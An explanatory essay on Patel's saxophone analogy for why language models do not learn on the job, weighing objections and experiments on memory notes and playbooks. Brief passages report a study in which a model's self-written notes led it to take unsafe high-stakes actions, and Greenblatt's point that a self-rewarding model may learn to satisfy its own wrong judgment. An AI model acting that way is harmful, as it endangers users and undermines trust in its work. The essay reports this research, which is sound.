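# Dwarkesh Patel's saxophone analogy for why language models do not learn on the job

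## What does the saxophone analogy say, and what does each part stand for?

The saxophone analogy is a thought experiment about why large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not get better at a job by doing it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published it on 2 June 2025 in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that could take over nearly all knowledge work. Patel subtitled the essay "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". Continual learning, which he also calls learning on the job, is a system's ability to keep improving from experience after its release. His forecasts for AGI depend heavily on current models lacking this ability.

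A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into one, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel asks the reader to imagine a different method, in which a student gets only one attempt. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play the music of Charlie Parker, the bebop virtuoso, without any practice. When he fails too, the teacher refines the instructions for the student after him. Patel thinks no child would learn this way, however good the instructions became. Yet he argues that users have no other way to teach a language model anything.

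### Weights, sessions and forgetting

A language model is a network of connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model produces useful outputs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer for general readers, equates learning with this adjustment. The weights normally stay fixed after the developer releases the model, so praising or correcting a chatbot does not change them. Developers release updated models centrally, every few weeks or months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), not after each conversation.

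In use, a model works from its weights and its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic says several of its current Claude models have windows of a million tokens. The model loses what it picks up in a session, a continuous stretch of work, when the session ends, unless somebody saves it as text or trains it into the weights.

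Models do learn during a session from examples and corrections in the context window, while their weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a model adapts to a new task from a handful of worked examples in the prompt.

Changing the weights of a trained model requires further training, called fine-tuning. One form of training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to make rewarded behavior more likely. The standard worry about fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses earlier abilities because new training overwrites the weights that held them.

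Sources disagree about how serious this worry still is. Transformer says forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the toy networks of the 1980s. The researcher's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pretrained models forget much less than small ones, and that developers' long series of training stages would fail if they did not. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) treats the damage as proportional to how far an update moves the model. The point about training stages seems right for a developer who chooses the data and mixes old material with new. It is less reassuring for a model that would learn from whatever millions of users typed, and Transformer adds that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist.

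### The parts of the story

Each student stands for a new session, in which the same model has the same weights but none of the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes this for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Every session starts with a fresh context window, and knowledge carries over through an instruction file that the user writes and "auto memory" notes that Claude writes for itself.

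Such texts correspond to the notes in the story, which stand for anything written that passes from one session to the next, including prompts, summaries and memory files. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its auto memory at the start of a session, and Anthropic advises users to keep an instruction file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. The company also suggests adding to the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, whereas the saxophone teacher writes notes after a student's first mistake.

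The teacher stands for the user. Practice, which the story takes away, is the child's blowing, listening and adjusting, and it stands for a change in the model's weights. A model starts its next session with the same weights as before, whereas practice would have changed the child slightly between lessons.

The child's dismissal at the first mistake fits less well. A user can correct the model and continue the session, and in-context learning then partly serves the purpose that practice serves for the child. The dismissal better represents the end of the session, whenever that comes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised several larger doubts about the comparison that same month in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, including that a model can take in far more notes than any child.

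### The podcast work behind it

The analogy came out of Patel's disappointment with language models. He estimates that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast's post-production. He wanted models to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well, find clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model better than almost anything else, but he rated the models five out of ten at them.

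That score impressed him, but it bothered him that it didn't improve. Rewording the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in people. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what his audience responds to and adjusting how they worked. So although Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite a transcript, he still paid a person to do it.

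The co-written essay is his most telling example because the model did learn during the session. Patel would give it an outline and ask it to draft one passage at a time. For about the first four paragraphs every suggestion was bad, so he rewrote the paragraph himself, showed the model his version and told it bluntly that its own had failed. After that it began to offer good suggestions. When the session ended, it lost its feel for his style because it had no way to keep what it had learned.

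### Two ways out, and why Patel rejects them

Patel considers fine-tuning with RL as a way to make the lessons stick, but he objects that it does not resemble the deliberate, adaptive way people improve. Nobody built his editors a separate training environment for each subtask of their work, and he doubts they would have become good if they had needed one.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes a method in which the customer uploads a set of prompts and writes a grader, a program that gives each of the model's answers a numerical score. The system samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A few dozen to a few hundred examples are enough to start, but writing the grader is harder. OpenAI recommends the method for unambiguous tasks, on which qualified experts working separately would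 reach the same answer, and two good editors may well choose different clips from the same interview. OpenAI lists style among the things a grader can reward, so this doesn't rule the method out. But somebody has to turn a sense of what the audience likes into a score before training can begin, whereas an editor develops that sense while doing the work.

Patel imagines that a smarter model might use general feedback to create its own practice problems with checkable answers, then train on them. In 2025 he thought this sounded very hard, and he did not know how well it would generalize to different kinds of tasks.

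A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he added another reason, sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Models can learn a lot from a little experience in the context window, but much less when training changes their weights. Products that keep learning after release therefore learn one thing from all their users. His example is autocomplete in the code editor Cursor, which trains on more than 400 million requests a day to predict which edits users will accept. A human may be able to learn plenty from one person's working session, but he thinks it contains too little to train a model.

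The other workaround leaves the model's weights unchanged. Claude Code can "compact" a long session by replacing the conversation with a summary and continuing from there. Patel expects this to be brittle outside software engineering, because so much of the work in software is already text, while summaries in other fields have to capture tacit experience, which is skill that people cannot fully put into words, such as an editor's ear for a sentence. Even in software, he had seen Claude Code often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

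This last example is weaker evidence about tacit experience than it looks, because the reason for an optimisation is easy to write down, for instance in a code comment. The summary could have included that reason but left it out. Anthropic has since let users tell Claude Code what a summary should keep, and rules in a project's main instruction file survive compaction. That helps with losses a user can foresee. The essay-writing example is closer to Patel's point, since he might have struggled to write down what the model had picked up from his rewrites.

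A footnote to the 2026 essay estimates how much data a model holds during a session, before any of it is summarized. Patel uses the example of Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights come to about 0.075 bits per training token. In use, it stores about 320 kilobytes of internal working data for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. Much of that data may be redundant, and storing data is not the same as learning, but the figures help explain why a model can be so quick within a session and why a page of summary is a poor substitute for the session itself.

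### From June 2025 to August 2026

Patel has told the story three times, and the versions differ in ways that matter.

| | June 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the notes | The teacher | The student | The student |
| When the student stops | At the first mistake | After a first go | After a first session |
| What the next student faces | Charlie Parker, cold | A first go at the instrument | Playing proficiently at the first try |
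| What Patel concludes | No child learns the saxophone from instructions alone | Passing notes to yourself does not build new skills | Even an endless line of note-writers could not produce a text that is enough |

The June 2026 version appears in a footnote about "dreaming", Patel's term for a speculative process in which a model builds a simulation of the work it has encountered, rehearses in it and updates its weights as a result. This is close to the self-made practice he had found so hard to picture a year earlier. By contrast, he calls compaction a simulacrum of continual learning.

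In the footnote, Patel distinguishes his idea from a product with the same name. Claude Code's full source code had accidentally become public on 31 March 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) listed among the unreleased features one that reviews the latest session and carries lessons over to later conversations. Patel guessed that this would mostly mean the model writing text files for itself, and dismissed the idea: "I just don't think you can accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes." The "dreaming" that Anthropic had launched in May for a related service fits his guess. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that goes through past sessions, extracts patterns and tidies the stored memories, but mentions no change to the weights.

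By then the analogy no longer had a teacher, and the student wrote the notes herself. This matches how the products had changed, since Claude Code now keeps its own memory. It also makes the student's task harder in one respect, because she has to work out for herself what went wrong.

*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) contains Patel's strongest version of the claim. An infinite queue of students waits outside the music hall. None has ever played, and each may add to the notes. Patel holds that no text they could write together would let the Nth student play proficiently at the first try, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain. This is a much stronger claim than in the earlier versions because he now says that notes of any kind would fail, even with the standard lowered from Charlie Parker to proficiency. He extends it to "a lot of" the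 skills and knowledge that AI will need at work, which leaves room for exceptions.

### Three claims inside one story

It is easy to accept or reject the analogy whole. It contains three separate claims, though, and different evidence bears on each.

- **Notes are the only channel users have.** This is a claim about products, and taken literally it is too strong. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning to developers, Transformer reports that Google lets customers of its Vertex AI platform adjust Gemini models, and anyone with the hardware can train a model whose weights are free to download. Patel himself brings up fine-tuning straight after making the claim, so he presumably means the only practical channel for an ordinary user. On that reading OpenAI has been moving in his direction. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026 and to mostly inactive customers on 2 July, and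 from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs.

- **Notes work badly in practice.** Patel's hundred hours are evidence for this, but they are one man's experience with the models and tools of early 2025. The claim is about degree and can change with each new model. Experiments can test it by comparing learners who have notes with learners who have none, or with learners who can practise.

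- **No notes could ever suffice.** Here anecdotes are of little use. However many bad notes someone collects, a better set might exist, while a single text that let a beginner perform well at the first try would refute the claim for that skill. If it holds for a skill, then notes for that skill will also disappoint in practice. The reverse does not follow: notes may disappoint today only because people and models write them poorly.

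## Is a language model really like a beginner with a page of notes?

Patel's students have never held a saxophone, whereas a language model starts every session with what it learned in training. Transformer suggests that models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. Written advice is more useful to a student who already knows a lot, just as a page about the saxophone would help a professional clarinettist more than a child.

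*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* offers a closer comparison to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. This preserves Patel's complaint that models retain nothing new, but doesn't imply that they start out ignorant. In the essay that introduced the analogy, Patel allowed that models might start out better than the average person at many tasks. He objects that they don't improve from there. The comparison to a beginner is therefore fair only when a job requires something the model didn't learn in training.

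### Sending the same student back

Patel's teacher gets a new child each time, so she cannot tell whether a better performance came from better notes or from a more gifted child. Zvi points out that a language model's user doesn't have this problem, because they can keep sending in "the exact same student in the same mental state". A model's answers vary somewhat from run to run, but a user can give two versions of the notes to many copies of the model, compare the average results and keep the better version.

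This works only if the task can start over too. Discussing RL in his June 2026 essay, Patel points out that a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout, and nobody can rerun a court case or an election campaign. The same limit applies to anyone testing notes. Patel could try a hundred prompts on one old transcript and compare the results with his editor's version. Testing a hundred ways of choosing clips would be harder, because the audience is the real judge and sees each new clip only once.

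### Longer notes, and notes that run

A teacher's instructions might fill a few pages, but Zvi notes that a user can give a model hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens at once, and let it look things up in far larger collections. The user can also split a job among several copies of the model, each with its own instructions, or have the model write software tools for the parts it does badly.

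Zvi thinks that in the essay-writing example, Patel simply failed to use what was available. A few rewritten paragraphs were enough to teach the model Patel's style, so Patel could save a set of them and start every session with it. Zvi suggests adding a code comment to protect the optimisation that Claude Code kept undoing, though in June 2025 he didn't know whether models would follow it.

The suggestion about rewrites is the better of the two, because examples can show what their author cannot describe. Patel does not have to explain what was wrong with the model's paragraph if he can show it next to his own version. People can pass on some tacit skills through text this way, at least when the skill produces text, but a saxophonist's tone is harder to put on a page.

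Zvi also takes the saxophone literally. He is confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play the instrument essentially perfectly. He concedes that the language model alone could not do it. But a program is text, so one session can save it for the next, which could then produce the music on the first try without having learned to play. That would satisfy someone who only wanted the music. The approach requires a task that somebody can specify precisely, though, and Patel's editors are valuable because they judge things he has trouble specifying.

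Finally, Zvi thinks Patel has invested very little compared with what it takes to train a person. Many employees cost more than they bring in for years, and an American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and a residency. A hundred hours divided among several tools is little by comparison. Patel would probably answer, as he says in his essay, that his editors did much of the learning themselves by noticing things, while he had to supply every improvement to the models' instructions.

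### Learning within a session

Patel raised his complaint with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel now rated models perhaps seven out of ten at finding clips, up from the five he had given them for his podcast tasks in 2025, but he still could not help them improve as he could an employee. He asked when a model would match a video editor who had spent six months learning what he and his audience liked.

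Amodei expects a capable enough model to do the job by using a computer as an employee would. Before making a cut, it would in effect gather its own notes by looking through earlier interviews, past edits and the audience's reactions online, and by asking Patel and his staff questions.

He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term." He said that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and that he would need days or weeks to read a million words. He placed in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and a model's original training between human learning and evolution. If he is right, the saxophone student is a poor match for both stages, because she starts the lesson with less than a trained model has and learns less from reading.

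Amodei's main evidence was coding agents. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's codebase, meaning all of its source code, but Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase was not among the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel answered that coding had advanced so fast because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this conceded the point, because if reading the codebase is enough, the context window has supplied everything the engineer would have had to learn on the job.

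Amodei has the better argument about knowledge of a particular project. But the model learned to program during training, not by reading the codebase. Coding agents are therefore good evidence that a skilled worker can learn about a new workplace from text, but much weaker evidence that a worker can learn a new skill that way. Patel's question about other jobs also remains open, because the answer depends on how much of what experienced workers know has been written down.

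They also disagreed about how far context windows can be extended. Patel said that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had then stayed in roughly that range, and that users found models worse at handling very long inputs. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said models may do worse when developers train them on shorter texts than users later give them. Patel took this as a hint that training on short tasks does not carry over well to long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. Several Claude models now accept a million tokens, but that does not show that they use long inputs as well as short ones.

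### Training a model to write better notes

Notes may work poorly because models write them badly. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a blog post from early 2026, argues this and proposes dividing notes into short "memories", which always stay in the context window, and longer documentation, which the model keeps on disk and opens when needed. Writing good memories is hard because the model has to identify what it has learned that a fresh copy would lack, and predict how that copy will respond to a few words about it. Some models also overuse their notes. The post reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, tends to bring up irrelevant ones.

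The remedy proposed in *Prosaic Continual Learning* is to make note-writing part of RL. A model finishes a task and writes notes, and fresh copies then use those notes to attempt more tasks. The reward depends on how well the copies do, with a penalty for longer notes. As a rough guess, the paper suggests drawing 89% of the new tasks from the same kind of work, 10% from unrelated work and 1% from exact repeats. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes.

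The post also estimates how long the space would last. It reserves half of a million-token window for the current task, which leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the memories and compress them. These numbers are invented, and the post treats them as close to a worst case. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

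Nobody had tested the scheme when the post appeared. It also needs later tasks that a program can score, so it would suit coding better than choosing clips. Still, a company that uses notes instead of changing the model's weights can keep its private information out of the training data, and it does not have to redo its custom training whenever a new model comes out.

The post accepts that notes supply information and that a model becomes more intelligent only with the next release. One reader argued, using chess as an example, that a model can learn the rules from its context window but cannot reach the level of the best human players that way, even with as many games to study as they had. The post's author replied that Claude can play a newly invented game to some extent after reading the rules, and that notes about its mistakes would help the next copy play better. Both can be right, because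 steady improvement would answer the complaint that notes work badly but would not show that notes could ever make a player proficient.

### Does learning have to look like practice?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted much of the original essay but thought Patel had dismissed RL too quickly. In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles an RL update. They may hear how it went from a colleague or judge the result themselves. A model could train on both kinds of signal without anyone building a separate environment for each part of the job.

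Greenblatt thought this worked less well for models because they learn less from each update and judge their own work less reliably, especially once training pushes them to satisfy that judgment. A model that rewards itself for good prose may learn to write whatever it wrongly judges to be good. He considered both weaknesses matters of degree, and both were improving. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but no company offered it as an easy feature.

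A large enough difference of degree can still be decisive. Patel uses the figure that models in training are one millionth as sample-efficient as humans, and a gap anywhere near that size would stop a model from learning much from one user's week. But he has also moved towards Greenblatt's position. His June 2026 essay describes on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to make the predictions it would make if it had the context of a long session. The method needs no grader, and it gives a training signal at every token instead of one reward for a whole attempt. It still relies on the model learning the right things during the session.

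Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel's mistake is comparing language models with people. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he likens the industry to engineers who have stopped trying to build a bird and want to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible. He expects language model systems to learn continually, though not as humans do, and thinks more scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

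Patel's complaint was that models don't improve on the job, so he could accept any mechanism that worked, even one unlike a person's. Lambert's argument is therefore largely a forecast, which Patel doubts partly because of how developers spend their money. In the Amodei interview, he asked why companies build training environments to teach models Slack and other individual programs if a model that learns on the fly is already emerging. He also points to robots in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that people need very little training to operate today's robots by remote control, so he blames the learning algorithm more than the hardware or a shortage of data.

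Amodei answered that the environments are meant to give the model broad training. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a wide sample of the web and generalized much better. He expects broader training to help in RL too. This is a reasonable explanation for building many environments, but it doesn't show whether the resulting model will learn an unfamiliar job well.

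### A science the model has never met

Another AI safety researcher, Steven Byrnes, makes the most detailed argument on Patel's side in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). His examples of real continual learning are the human brain and game-playing systems such as AlphaZero. Each has a way of choosing its next action and a rule for permanently changing its weights, and gets better the longer it runs.

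Byrnes imagines putting a giant textbook in a model's context window, on a whole new science wildly different from anything in its training data. He is sure that the model could not understand the field, criticize it or build on it. In a more specific version, a developer trains a model on data with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, or anything derived from it. The developer then gives the model linear algebra textbooks and asks hard questions that the books do not answer directly.

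Byrnes expects failure because of how models compute. A model produces one token at a time, and for each token it processes the text through a fixed number of layers, each building on the ones before. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes doubts that a model can work through that whole chain in one pass through its layers. The model's weights don't change between tokens, so the textbook is just as unfamiliar at the next token, whereas reading the first nine chapters changes a human student's brain before they reach the tenth.

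He adds that if this student could send her finished notes back to herself before the course, they would not help much, because she would still need weeks to learn the concepts. This is very close to the saxophone story, but learning the concepts is purely intellectual, so the argument does not depend on physical skill.

One reader objected that models can write out their reasoning. A conclusion from the last layers becomes text, and the first layers can start from that text on the next pass. RL might teach a model to write explanations that suit it especially well. Byrnes replied that such reasoning only adds pages to the textbook. The objection has some force, since writing out reasoning does let models solve problems that are too long for a single pass. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had tested whether it would work for many new concepts that build on one another. He also warned readers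 not to conclude that language models are dumb or could never scale to superintelligence.

### The cost of keeping everything

Even if a model could learn anything in a long enough session, somebody would have to store the session. Patel puts the working data for Llama 3 70B at 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens take up about 320 gigabytes. The model's weights, 70 billion numbers of two bytes each, take up about 140 gigabytes, so a session is larger than the weights after about 440,000 tokens. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each user's session is different.

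In the interview, Patel spoke of context windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens to hold six months of experience. At Llama's rate, those would need 3.2 or 32 terabytes for a single worker. Video would add up faster, since Patel puts an hour of it at around a million tokens. The footage of one three-hour interview would alone take nearly a terabyte.

He concludes that session data cannot keep growing and that what a model learns has to go back into the weights. He argues that people compress their experience instead of keeping a full record of it, and he thinks the compression helps them generalize.

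The figures come from one model, and Patel mentions techniques that shrink the working data. He doesn't think architecture is the fundamental bottleneck. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* estimated that about $10 of chip time per million tokens would let a provider give each user 85 gigabytes of personal state, but said a method for putting deep skills into it was missing. Plain text avoids the storage problem because a million tokens fit in a few megabytes, but the notes then have to preserve whatever made the session useful.

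### Which claims do the objections affect?

| Objection | Claim it bears on | How far it gets |
|---|---|---|
| The model is already trained and can restart in the same state | Notes work badly in practice | Notes become more useful, and easier to test where the task can restart too |
| Notes can be long and include examples and programs | Notes work badly in practice; no notes could ever suffice | Examples can convey a writing style, and a program can sometimes make the skill unnecessary |
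| Coding agents learn a project by reading it | Notes work badly in practice; no notes could ever suffice | Text can be enough for knowledge of a workplace, but the skill came from training |
| Developers can train models to write notes | Notes work badly in practice | A plausible remedy, untested when proposed |
| RL differs from human learning only in degree | Notes are the only channel users have | Weight updates could be a second channel, but this says nothing about how good notes can be |
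| AI need not learn as people do | None of the three | It disputes how much the missing ability matters |

Byrnes's thought experiment supports the claim that no notes could be enough, but only for skills that depend on concepts missing from a model's training. Patel's storage figures support the weaker conclusion that keeping whole sessions instead of writing good notes takes a lot of storage.

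## How well do people and models learn when they have only notes?

*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), by Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, describes an experiment that closely resembles Patel's queue of saxophone students. The researchers arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games, with only two lives per game and instructions that covered little more than which keys to use. Afterwards they left a message for the next person in the chain, who read it before playing and could edit it before passing it on. Players earned a bonus that depended partly on how well their successor did.

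The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player and needed about as many lives, although each player in a chain had at most two. The chains were at a disadvantage because each new player started again from the first level, while lone players resumed at the level where they had died.

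### Rules and skills

The messages explained what the objects on the screen did, what to aim for and what to avoid. Someone who reads that she must pick up a key before going to the door has learned a rule, which she can apply as soon as she understands it. A skill takes repeated attempts even when she already knows exactly what to do. A saxophonist can get rules from a fingering chart, but she has to practice to develop skills like steady breath and quick fingers.

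The chains show some sign of this difference. In some games the results varied widely between players, which Tessler and colleagues attributed to differences in video-game ability, especially in games that required keyboard dexterity. A player sometimes failed the first level even with a message from someone who had just beaten the whole game. The next player could often beat the game again, because the advice had usually survived.

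The experiment therefore counts against Patel's strongest claim, that no notes could ever suffice, but only for tasks that consist mostly of rules. Even for those tasks the evidence is limited, because the players were adults who could already use a keyboard and each had two lives to practise with.

### The same relay with AI agents

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) adapted the design for language models and built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the agent has set the dials correctly and made one further move. If the agent takes too long, everything stops. The agent has to work this out from what happens on the screen. Names are invented words, so the agent cannot infer their meaning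 from its training. Each attempt, called a life, changes the layout but keeps the rules.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with eight agents that played one life each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. Liu also tested agents with no information, and agents with a note, also limited to 300 characters, in which the world's designer had stated all the rules. A life scores from zero to five marks, and the fifth mark is the goal.

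| Model | Told nothing | Chain of notes | Own full history | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

The two middle columns give averages over the fifth to eighth lives. Every model learned from the notes, but gained 19% to 48% less than it did from its own full history. For most models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent after four lives.

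The last column shows that a fresh agent with a good note could play almost perfectly on the first try. The design guaranteed this, because Liu included a world only if a test model succeeded with the designer's note. The result doesn't show how many real jobs can be explained in a page of notes, but it does show that the chains' losses didn't come from agents being unable to act on the rules or from 300 characters being too few to state them.

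### What fails to pass on

To find the cause, Liu ran two more kinds of chain on the ten worlds where each of three models had lost the most. When every new agent could read the complete record of earlier lives, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.29, against 4.24 for the single agent that had lived through them, so changing the agent did not lower the score. When the next agent got only a 300-character note but the note's writer could read the complete record, the score was 3.47. It was 1.65 in the ordinary chain, where each writer saw only the previous note and one life.

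About 70% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss came from summarizing summaries. The share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarizing a full record.

Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions, but some rules take several lives to work out. Until then, the evidence is a few odd observations. An agent that doesn't know they matter leaves them out of its note, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. GPT-6.1 Sol's chains kept a correct fact from one note to the next 89% of the time, but added a missing one only 14% of the time. They lost almost nothing in worlds that a single agent solved within two lives.

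Better instructions to the note writer barely helped, and Liu saw no improvement from asking for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open. When the limit on notes was raised from 300 to 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the notes had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a simpler case of the same limit. Agents that inherited a memory of where to find ore in a virtual world almost always succeeded, while those whose inherited memory ended before the discovery did no better than agents with no inherited memory.

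These results support Patel's complaint about compaction, because a program that keeps updating one summary of a long session is also summarizing summaries. But they suggest an easier remedy than changing the weights. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the context window and writing each new summary from it.

It is less clear why people's chains kept up with lone players when the models' chains did not, and nobody has yet tested people in Liu's worlds. People had two lives each and played the same levels as their predecessors, whereas Liu's agents had one life and a new layout every time. People also edited the message they inherited, but asking GPT-6.1 Sol to do this raised its score only to 1.98.

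### Playbooks that help and playbooks that harm

Many agent systems keep a playbook, a list of lessons that the agent writes after each task and reads before later ones. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems with three open-weight models. The tasks were operating apps through code, shopping online and doing household chores in a text simulation. Average success was 54.1 out of 100 with no playbook and 55.5 with the whole playbook.

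Although the average gain was small, individual playbooks had very large effects in both directions. One raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on household chores from 74.9 to 97.5. Another lowered its score on the app tasks by 69.6 points, from 78.4. The same procedure could produce a helpful or a harmful playbook. When Pham and colleagues gave the model more detailed feedback and presented the same training tasks in three different orders, the resulting playbooks scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0.

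The agents could not tell good lessons from bad ones. One harmful group of lessons included a rule that the agent must always give a concrete answer when it marks a task as complete, but many of the tasks expected no answer. With such rules in the prompt, the model gave an answer anyway on 69% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The agent had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

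Pham and colleagues replaced this judgment with an experiment. They sorted each playbook's lessons into eight blocks and gave each block a 50% chance of being included on every practice task. To estimate a block's effect, they subtracted the average success without it from the average success with it, since random inclusion evens out the effects of the other blocks. They kept the blocks that helped, then tested the trimmed playbooks, the full ones and no playbook on new practice tasks, and used whichever scored best.

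Average success rose to 66.9, compared with 53.8 when the agents chose their own lessons. Most of the improvement came from the last step, since growing three playbooks and using the best one, or none if all of them did harm, already gave 66.4. This puts into practice Zvi's idea of sending the same student back, and it requires practice tasks that resemble the real work and have measurable results.

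### Feedback from the job

A company could also collect lessons from an agent's ordinary work. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tried this on 97 simulated banking requests that an agent can handle correctly only by following a library of about 700 policy documents. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Each agent received every request four times from a simulated customer whose wording varied, and the agent's weights never changed.

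Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when the model was told only whether it had succeeded and wrote its own lessons, and to 17.0% when it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. On its fourth attempt, it solved 48 of the 97 requests, up from 26 on its first.

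These are real gains from notes alone, but they look more like learning individual rules than becoming a better bank clerk. All the agents tried every request once before repeating any, so late in the first round the agents with memory already had lessons from most of the other requests. Yet in that round they succeeded about as often as agents without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because success on each request depends on a rule specific to that request.

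Results also depended on which model wrote the notes. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, compared with 17.0% when it read its own. Sonnet had solved many more of the requests, so it had more to pass on. In Patel's analogy, a better saxophone student would presumably leave better notes too.

Correct notes can still mislead when circumstances change. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time if they had done the earlier task themselves, and 88% if the researchers had written the earlier history and included a step that checks the result. The agents copied that step, so text can pass on at least one good habit. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users waived confirmation for trivial coding chores. Claude Sonnet 4.6's own notes then led it to take unsafe actions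 in 66% to 81% of high-stakes tests, up from under 1% without notes.

### Do people improve faster?

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on 20 new text games with deliberately odd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times, and between 21 and 30 college students tried each one.

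After scoring worse than on their previous attempt, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people change strategy more readily. The evidence is weak because it rests on 39 setbacks among people and 238 among agents, so the gap could easily be chance. The agents were six versions of Claude Opus 5 that differed in their memory, including one with none. The people were the three highest scorers on each game, and picking people for their best score favors those who set new personal bests.

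On a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible result, the average person's best score was 43.6, and people improved by 10.4 points between their early and late attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, running in the coding program OpenCode, reached 80.1 and improved by 23.0 points. Only the best player of each game did better, with an average best score of 84.3. However, OpenCode kept the earlier attempts available in the same session, so Claude's result is evidence of strong in-context learning more than of learning from notes.

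In tests by Li and colleagues, averaged over three models, agents that could reread complete transcripts of earlier attempts improved by 11.4 points, and agents that wrote themselves short lessons improved by 10.0. Agents with no memory got slightly worse. Notes were almost as good as full transcripts on average, and slightly better with Claude Opus 5.

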